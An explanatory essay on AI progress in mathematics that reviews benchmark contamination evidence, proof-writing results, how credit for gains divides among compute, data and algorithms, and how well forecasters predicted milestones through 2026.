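Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, altered all 1,051 problems set in the Putnam competition between 1938 and 2024. Some versions only rename the variables, sometimes misleadingly (a volume might be called "surfacearea"). Others change the setting and the answer but keep the plan of the proof. For example, one original problem concerns a buoy with two cones, and in the altered version the buoy has only one.

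All 18 models, including the strongest, did worse on the altered problems. Renaming lowered scores by 2 to 3 points on average, and a new setting lowered them by 8 to 12. When a model failed on a renamed problem, giving it the start of an expert solution often helped, but this helped little when the setting was new. Hao and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is carrying a plan over to a new setting. Difficulty may again explain part of the drop, since the buoy's ideal proportions change from a simple square root to the solution of a cubic equation.

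### Contests held after a model's release

Testing models on new contests avoids the difficulty of writing or altering problems, and nobody can train a model on a contest that hasn't taken place. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on each contest soon after it happens, giving them four attempts at each problem.

The MathArena paper checked AIME 2024 for contamination by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. Most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than the adjustment predicted, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview did nearly 60 points better. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous university-run tournament, which supports contamination as the explanation. The paper also counts choosing a model by its test score as contamination, so the gap doesn't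 show that every developer trained on the 2024 problems.

The table compares developers' reported AIME 2024 scores with *MathArena*'s results on two contests held in February 2025, after all three models were released.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was just as large on an exam that neither model could have seen. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each score could easily be off by 10 points, but chance can't explain a gap of 70 points.

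Even a new exam can include problems similar to ones already online. Researchers found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems, mostly easy ones. Even if o1 had solved all eight only because it had memorized them, it would still have scored about 55 percent without that help.

### Gains from random rewards

Alibaba's Qwen models also produced unusual evidence of contamination. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares attempts at the same problem, but assigned rewards at random. The model's score on 500 MATH problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

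Random rewards don't depend on whether an attempt is right, so their effects should cancel out on average. The researchers traced the gain to GRPO's clip function, which limits the size of each update and happens to favour whatever the model already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code in its reasoning, without running it, and solutions with code were more likely to be right. Training raised the share of solutions with code from 65 to more than 90 percent, which improved the model's results without teaching it any mathematics.

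*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers contamination as an explanation. Given the first 60 percent of the text of a MATH problem, the same Qwen model completed the rest word for word about 55 percent of the time. It never did so on a test published after the model's release. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the model more likely to produce answers it had already memorised. When the researchers trained it on newly generated calculations instead, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

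The two explanations could both be true, and each weakens any study of reinforcement learning that relies on Qwen models and MATH. They may also affect the finding by Yue and colleagues that base models overtake trained ones when given many attempts, because a memorised answer could appear in one of those attempts.

DeepSeek's results are stronger evidence of real gains. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-V3 scored 25 percent and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, scored 70 percent, a difference that memorised exam answers can't explain.

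### The dispute over FrontierMath

Keeping a test private should prevent contamination, but it requires trust in whoever has access. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch AI later apologised for not being more open about OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and access to most of the problems. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a set OpenAI had not seen.

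When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored only about 10 percent. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since OpenAI may have used far more computation per problem, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released o3 was not the same model as the one it had announced. But OpenAI reported the 25 percent itself, on a test it had paid for and under conditions that outsiders couldn't repeat, so that result deserves much less weight than o1's score on a new AIME.

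Epoch AI also released a corrected version of the problems in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42 percent of them. A wrong answer key usually lowers a good model's score, so these errors may have hidden some progress. By October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. That figure combines many models and attempts, and no single model would have scored as high in one try.

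### Right answers without valid proofs

Models cannot have memorized the answers to new problems, but most tests that use such problems still check only the final answer. Someone who works out 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 can guess that the first n odd numbers add up to n² and get full marks without knowing why this is true.

*MathArena* tested how well models wrote proofs for the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), right after the problems came out. Two expert judges marked each solution without knowing which model had written it, giving up to seven points for each of the six problems.

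| Model | USAMO 2025, out of 42 points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1 |
| o3 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 |

The median human contestant scored 15. o3-mini's low score is especially striking because it had scored 87 percent on AIME 2025 a month earlier. Part of the difference is that the USAMO, whose contestants have to qualify through earlier exams, is much harder than the AIME. But o3-mini earned only half a point on the first problem, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 6.5, so it struggled with more than the hardest problems.

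Proofs improved quickly after that. Four months later, experimental models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with written proofs. According to Epoch AI, xAI then reported that Grok 4 Heavy had solved two of the harder USAMO problems in the company's own test. No model was known to have solved the hardest USAMO problem. The public version of Google's Deep Think failed all ten attempts at Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which AlphaProof had solved a year earlier.

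### How much of the rise survives

On school word problems, nearly all of the gains were real. GPT-4o solved 93 percent of problems that its developers couldn't have trained it on, while the best system of 2021 needed a calculator and 100 attempts per problem to reach 55 percent on GSM8K.

The correction for MATH is less certain. Subtracting 20 points from o1's score of 94.8 percent, which is more than o1-mini lost on the deliberately harder problems in *MATH-Perturb*, would leave about 75 percent. The best score in 2021 was 6.9 percent, so more than three quarters of the rise would remain. Results on AIME 2025 suggest that 20 points is too large a correction for o1. Smaller open models need larger corrections than o1 does, and differences of a few points between models on any of these public tests mean very little.

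The evidence does not show that models writing in ordinary language could prove their answers. At the end of 2024, such a model could solve most AIME problems but earn almost nothing on olympiad proofs. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were exceptions, earning full marks for proofs of new problems.

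## How the credit has been divided among compute, data and algorithms

Most of the rise in scores was real, but the evidence is mixed on how much of it came from training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute about three quarters of the best ordinary models' scores on MATH Level 5 to training compute. Yet o1 far outscored GPT-4o on MATH, even though Epoch AI thinks training o1 probably took less than 20 percent more compute. Both findings could be right, because they concern different models and measure credit in different ways.

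### Measuring progress in units of compute

If a score that took 10²⁴ training operations in 2022 takes 10²³ in 2024, that counts as tenfold algorithmic progress. Researchers measure single techniques in the same unit. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

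1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hard one because usually nobody has trained the larger model, so Davidson and colleagues often give only a lower limit. For example, the smallest Minerva model beat the largest PaLM on MATH, and the largest PaLM took about 67 times as much compute to train as the smallest PaLM. Training on Minerva's mathematical text therefore helped at least as much as increasing compute about 67-fold.

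Measuring a technique by the extra compute needed to match its gain can also give absurd results. When extra compute barely raises a score, almost any useful technique seems equivalent to an enormous amount of it. PaLM gained only 7.3 points on MATH from 67 times more compute, or about 4 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, closing the 12.6-point gap between the smallest PaLM and the smallest Minerva would take about 1,400 times more compute. Davidson and colleagues got 1,700 from a similar straight-line fit, and 1.2 million when they included voting. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. Real scores follow an S-curve, so a straight-line fit is misleading here, as it was in the prediction that 10³⁵ parameters would be needed.

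Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found a similar problem in image recognition. Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress differed about tenfold depending on whether researchers measured the compute needed to reach an easy score or a hard one.

### Why shares of the credit need not add up

The share of credit assigned to model size and to mathematical text can depend on which is counted first. The smallest PaLM scored 1.5 percent on MATH, while the largest Minerva, which was bigger and also trained on mathematical text, scored 33.6 percent. If size is counted first, it adds 7.3 points and the text adds the other 24.8, or 77 percent of the gain. The text's share falls to 39 percent if it is counted first, because it then adds 12.6 points and size adds 19.5.

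The new training text and model size strengthen each other, so whichever is counted second gets the credit for their combined effect. Neither order is more correct. A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's credit over all possible orders. Here it gives 58 percent to the text and 42 percent to size, although the split is approximate because the largest Minerva model was trained on less of the new text than the smallest.

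Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the credit for improvements over AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. Algorithms got 65 percent of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, but only 41 percent for the improvement from AlexNet to BiT-L. The share can therefore vary considerably depending on which two models are compared, even within the same field.

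The split also depends on what counts as an algorithm. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of how much time language models save in office work, credits compute with 56 percent of the improvement and algorithms with 44 percent. The 44 percent covers everything other than compute, including what users learned about working with the models. Under the usual convention for language models, algorithmic progress includes better data, so DeepSeek's search for mathematical web pages counts too.

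### A regression across 800 models

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the causes statistically. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that they use as a broad measure of ability, and they repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5. They fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

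where y is the score and C is the training compute. The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and using it turns an S-curve into a straight line. The period effect represents progress that all developers share, the developer effect represents a company's own methods and data, and the model effect is whatever remains.

On MMLU-Pro, β is 0.789, so ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.789, or 2.2. A model that scored 50 percent would then score 69 percent. The period effect is 0.692 for models released from July 2024 onwards, compared with those released before October 2023. To convert this into compute, the researchers looked for the factor M that would have the same effect. Multiplying compute by M adds β × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds, so

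M = 10^(period effect / β) = 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in the last period to get the same score.

The results for MATH Level 5 give somewhat more credit to methods:

- Compute accounts for 75 percent of the best model's score in the first period and 73 percent in the last.
- Shared progress is worth 11 times the compute.
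- Even after the researchers removed the effects of period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th percentile would from 186 times more. On MMLU-Pro the factor was 41.

The 186-fold difference is consistent with the large gap between Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which used about the same compute. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have concentrated on mathematics. The way the study recorded compute probably also contributes to the difference. Its data include 770 models built from 211 base models, and most of the 770 inherit their base model's compute figure. If a developer trains a base model further on worked solutions, its MATH score can rise a lot while its recorded compute stays the same.

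### Weaknesses of the regression

The 75 percent is a share of one model's score, not of the improvement in scores, and it depends on where one starts counting compute. For MMLU-Pro, the corresponding shares are 77 percent in the first period and 88 percent in the last. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if counting starts at about 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny amount for a language model. Starting at 10²² operations would give 52 and 81 percent instead.

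The factor of 7.5 is also uncertain. Applying the same formula to the researchers' results for subgroups of models gives 1.7 for major developers' smaller models and 51 for their larger ones. The timing is strange too, because the regression shows no further shared progress after the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024), when the period effect had already reached 0.702.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Their results for MATH therefore exclude the largest jump of the period. They report that when the reasoning models are included, progress among the best models depends less on scale, although compute remains the largest factor.

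The researchers took compute figures for large closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. Its figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 operations, strongly affects the results because GPT-4.5 is the best model in the last period. To check how much these estimates mattered, the researchers repeated the MMLU-Pro analysis without them. The best model was then DeepSeek-V3, for which they used 10^25.8 operations.

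That estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is probably about 18 times too high. In the 6 × N × D rule, N should be the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token, but the researchers must have used all 671 billion. With 671 billion, the figure implies about 16 trillion training tokens, close to the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. With 37 billion, it would imply about 280 trillion, which isn't credible.

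This error inflates the share of progress they credit to compute. Between Llama 2-70B, the best model of the first period, and DeepSeek-V3, the log-odds on MMLU-Pro rose by about 1.8, of which the researchers credit 1.5 to compute. With the corrected figure of about 10^24.5 operations and the same β, compute would explain only about 0.5, or less than a third of the rise. The published breakdown is also inconsistent. Its parts add up to 1.2, but the total beside them is 2.5, and neither figure matches the change between the two models' scores.

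Compute clearly had a large effect, but the claim that it explains most of the progress among the best models depends heavily on guesses about closed models.

### What the gain from reasoning models was worth

Epoch AI studied the models that Mertens and colleagues left out. Its researchers fitted an S-curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score, then divided that amount by GPT-4o's training compute.

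Suppose that ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 8 and that GPT-4o scores 50 percent. A reasoning model that scored 89 percent would then have a gain of 10, and one that scored 98.5 percent would have a gain of 100. Near the top of a test, a few points can therefore change the estimate greatly.

Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training improved performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as much as using about 9 times GPT-4o's compute would have. Its estimates for different pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

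Users can turn extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it possible to separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking. Epoch AI compared both settings with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The gains multiply, so an equal split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

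How the credit is divided depends on how many tokens the model generates when answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. Some of the benefit credited to training may therefore come from longer outputs.

Epoch AI lists several other weaknesses:

- There are few models with known compute to fit a curve to, and test problems may have leaked into their training data.
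- Newer GPT models also had better pretraining methods. This makes extra compute look more powerful than it was, so the estimate for reasoning may be too low.
- The pairs of models are partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, for instance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training.

SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* supports comparing GPT-4o with o1, stating that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the analyst firm's claim. DeepSeek's models are more open, but comparing V3 with R1 isn't much cleaner. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already contained some of the gain that the comparison should measure.

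### What single techniques were worth

Reasoning training built on earlier techniques, and in 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated how much several of them improved performance. They used scores from other papers and ran no experiments themselves.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out steps | GSM8K | About 9 | Up to 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | GSM8K | More than 26 | About 200 times |
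| Verifier trained on steps instead of final answers | MATH | About 8 | None |
| Mathematical text | MATH | More than 67 | None |
| Mathematical text | GSM8K | Less than 9 | None |

The estimate for step labels shows how rough the method can be. In experiments by Lightman and colleagues, a model with about 200 times more pretraining compute scored 20 points higher, and step labels added 8 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times more compute.

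Most of these techniques needed very little extra training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a verifier took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute and that Minerva's extra training took about 10 percent. But some of the saving in training compute is offset by extra compute each time the model answers a question, which the compute-equivalent gain doesn't include. The gains also depend on the model. Written-out steps gave a smaller gain when Davidson and colleagues used results from newer models.

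Multiplying the gains from separate techniques doesn't reliably give their combined gain. For MATH, a factor of 67 from text and 8 from step labels would multiply to 536, but the two figures come from different models, and techniques often correct some of the same mistakes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap for changes to the design and training of small language models. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together gave only 7.9.

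### Gains that appear only at large scale

Pretraining has improved too, as usually measured by how well a model predicts text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares 103 Transformers with 127 other models and estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. It credits the Transformer with a factor of 7, which is about 20 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale (log(7) / log(20,000)), used because gains multiply. Despite these gains, the paper describes the growth of compute as the likely main cause of recent progress.

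These estimates assume that an innovation saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing Transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level, which takes more compute.

This happens when the error falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose the LSTM's error falls as C^−0.08 and the Transformer's as C^−0.10. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the Transformer needs compute proportional to C^0.8, so its compute advantage grows as C^0.2. Every thousandfold increase in C then makes that advantage about four times larger, even if neither design improves.

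Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute of a typical leading model in 2023. They estimate a gain of 352 times from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, 3.7 times from the better balance between parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues found, and 2.6 times from all the other changes they considered. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360 times. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, the changes they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10 times.

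Measured this way, the pace of progress depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are used for each token. As the models grow, their advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

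The introduction of the Transformer came before the period from 2019 to 2024. It already existed in 2017, and the best network of Saxton and colleagues was one. Compared with an early Transformer, the remaining factors of 3.7 and 2.6 multiply to a gain of only about 10-fold. If that is right, new designs and a better balance of parameters and text explain much less of the improvement in mathematics than the growth in training compute, which was about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 alone.

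However, the extrapolation is very long. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, fewer than the one Saxton and colleagues trained in 2019. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and left post-training out of their estimate, although both mattered a great deal for mathematics.

### The argument that most algorithmic progress is better data

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what others call algorithmic progress is better data. A later review by Epoch AI sets out his evidence. Developers once trained on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add synthetic examples aimed at the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars on data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 seem to have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to believe that design changes made DeepSeek-V3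 hundreds of thousands of times more efficient.

Patel and Han came closer to an experimental test in September 2026 with *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to the one used for OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets ranged from 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to much larger collections filtered by trained classifiers. They found that most of the improvement came from the data, but call it naive to conclude from this that work on models was unimportant.

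Evidence from general web text supports the argument less strongly. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although its creators claimed a factor of 10 for their own new dataset. Even a factor of 10 is far too small to explain a 20,000-fold improvement.

The argument is much stronger for mathematics. DeepSeek's small model gained almost nothing on MATH from extra general text and far more from a smaller amount of mathematical text. No realistic amount of general text would have closed that gap. One general dataset can be only moderately better than another on average and still contain far more of the few pages that teach mathematics.

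Counting everything in a dataset as data is also problematic, because some of it comes from other models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute for the larger model. The same problem arises with the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions.

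Reinforcement learning is just as hard to classify. Millidge accepts that it involved real algorithmic breakthroughs, but adds that it started working partly because pretraining data had made models good enough to earn some reward.

### Three steps on MATH with few other changes

Comparisons in which most things stayed the same avoid much of this uncertainty. Three of them cover important parts of the rise on MATH.

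| Step | MATH score | What changed | What makes the comparison imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM to Minerva, both with 540 billion parameters | 8.8% to 33.6% | 26 billion more training tokens, mostly mathematical | Training took about 10% more compute |
| Minerva with one answer to Minerva with voting | 33.6% to 50.3% | 64 attempts per problem instead of one | Answering took 64 times more compute |
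| GPT-4o to o1 | 60.3% to 94.8% | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | OpenAI has not confirmed that the base model was the same |

There is little doubt about what caused the first two steps. The third had two causes, and the estimate that they contributed equally comes from Claude models, not from o1. None of the three steps required a much larger pretraining run, so techniques and data clearly caused much of the rise.

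Compute still mattered. Training on mathematical text and voting both added more points to the largest model than to the smallest, so these gains would have been smaller without a large base model.

The table also leaves a gap between Minerva, at 33.6 percent with one answer, and GPT-4o, at 60.3 percent. Developers increased compute, improved data and changed post-training between those two models, and OpenAI has published too little to separate the effects of these changes. Estimates like those of Mertens and colleagues would be most useful for this part of the rise, but their compute figures are least reliable here.

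### Where the estimates agree

Most estimates agree that the training compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by several times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found about 3 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found about 6. They combined 38 tests into one scale of ability and assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

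where k is the benefit of more compute and b represents the quality of algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of Llama models that shared a training recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. But k differed between Llama families, and the plausible range ran from 1 to 50. Like most others, this estimate assumes that gains do not depend on scale.

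Mertens and colleagues got a similar result for MATH Level 5. Their 11-fold gain over about 1.6 years, counted from the midpoint of their first period to the midpoint of their last, works out to about 4.4-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got only 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, measured from the LSTM.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three well-known estimates that imply that the required compute halves every six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things. Two measure the compute needed to train a model, and the third measures the compute needed to run one, which has fallen mostly because small models learn from larger ones. Epoch AI's review also warns that the error ranges are very wide and that there is too little public data on post-training to show a trend.

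Researchers also broadly agree that compute and techniques strengthen each other, so no single split of the credit is correct for every model. They disagree mainly over how much of the rest belongs to data and how much to methods that work well only at large scale.

Researchers could settle much of this by training models with recipes from 2019 and 2024, pairing each recipe with text from each year and using several amounts of compute. The results would show whether newer recipes, newer data or both help more as compute grows. Patel and Han have tried the part of this experiment that combines different recipes with different data. For mathematics, researchers would also need to train a version of every model with the same reinforcement learning, then test all the models on new problems with the same limit on thinking.

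The largest runs would be very expensive. Explaining the jump from GPT-4o to o1 would be much cheaper, because OpenAI presumably already has the necessary models. It would only have to test the base model and versions from different stages of reinforcement learning, with the same number of tokens allowed for each model's answers, and publish the scores and the compute used.

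## What forecasters expected and what happened

People who understand the causes of progress should be able to predict it, at least roughly. In August 2021, a group of forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. Many later forecasts about AI and mathematics were also too low, though one was almost exact and another was too high.

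### Forecasts for MATH

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create MATH, had commissioned the 2021 forecast from Hypermind, a platform that awards prizes for accurate predictions. The 60 to 70 participants also predicted scores of 21 percent for June 2023, 31 percent for June 2024 and 52 percent for June 2025. These figures seemed high to Steinhardt because the best score at the time was 6.9 percent. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 percent on the day the first forecast came due, about three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

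The prizes were small, so the participants may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a prediction about 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50 percent even then.

Forecasts improved once people had seen Minerva. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared several of them with the June 2023 record on the MATH dataset, 69.6 percent. His own forecast had given a 41 percent chance of a result that low or lower. The median answer to *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was 76.3 percent, almost 7 points too high.

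In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. Steinhardt attributes this to their overlooking Minerva. By the final stage, the AI experts' median forecast was 80 percent, and they gave a 5 percent chance of a score above 95 percent. The best score was 94.8 percent, the figure Metaculus used to resolve Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

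| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| MATH, 2024 | AI experts, 2022 | 80% | 94.8% |
| MATH, June 2025 | Hypermind, 2021 | 52% | At least 94.8% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |

### Why most forecasts were too low

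The estimate that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters for MATH came from extending a straight line, a mistake the Hypermind forecasters did not make. Their forecasts are close to an S-curve in which the odds of a right answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) roughly double every year. The odds were 0.07 in 2021, and the forecasts imply 0.15, 0.27, 0.45 and 1.08 for 2022 through 2025.

The actual odds rose almost 14-fold in the first year, to 1.01. They slightly more than doubled in the second year, to 2.3, and then rose eightfold by September 2024, to 18. The forecasters were therefore about right on the pace of progress in the second year but missed the jumps before and after it, which came with Minerva and o1.

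Scores can be low shortly before a large jump. The largest PaLM model scored only about 2 points above the 2021 record before extra training and voting raised its score to 50.3 percent. The forecasters had no scores from a system that combined a large model, mathematical text, written-out steps and voting, so their trend didn't include the combined effect of all four.

Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 is more informative because he listed possible causes in advance and later estimated how much each had contributed. The numbers are percentage points on MATH.

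| Cause | Steinhardt's estimate in 2022 | His estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to choose an answer than voting | 8, possibly 25 | Not counted |
| More training on mathematical text | 5 | −1 |
| Better written-out steps | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More pretraining text | Not considered | 2 |

His later estimates add up to 18 points, close to the actual rise of 19, but they are partly guesses because OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4. For example, he estimated the 8 points for better steps by analogy. OpenAI had trained the model on its own correct solutions to get a consistent format, and Steinhardt knew that similar training had raised a GSM8K score from 74 to 82 percent. OpenAI's step verifier would have added about 10 more points, but it did not count because OpenAI had trained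 it on test problems.

The list did not include reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, which OpenAI credits for o1's performance. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2024 was 80.7 percent, 14 points below o1's score.

Reasoning models already existed when forecasters made their FrontierMath predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was within one percentage point of the result. Soon after the survey opened, o3 raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent. Forecasts seem to do better when the main methods are already known, although the evidence is only a handful of cases. The participants were also unusual, as half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

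### Gold at the olympiad

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and AI experts put it at 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

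When Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their odds, Google had not yet published chain-of-thought prompting or Minerva. Formal proof was the obvious route to an olympiad medal, but the best Lean prover solved less than a third of the much easier miniF2F problems. Even after o1, prediction markets in mid-2025 put the chance below 20 percent, though under slightly stricter rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025). In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that reinforcement learning on long proofs would require more human graders than anyone could hire.

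In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked within the contest's time limits, without tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of Gemini, and the olympiad's coordinators confirmed that result.

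The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the model's olympiad result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. They said the model had received very little olympiad-specific training and could think for hours, while o1 had thought for seconds. They did not share technical details or the cost per problem, so outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had avoided the grading problem that Tao described.

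Many mathematicians still expected research to be much harder. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wrote that the result was obviously not clear evidence that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis. Contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought the likely obstacles included long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but that some might soon disappear.

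### From hard exercises to open problems

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of what Epoch AI calls research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43. The corrections can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

Tier 4 problems have answers that their authors already know, but in 2026 AI systems also began to solve problems that nobody had solved. In April, GPT-5.4 solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Dahlgren, in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, singles it out as the first of these that experts had seriously tried and failed to solve. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a much more famous Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent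 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match.

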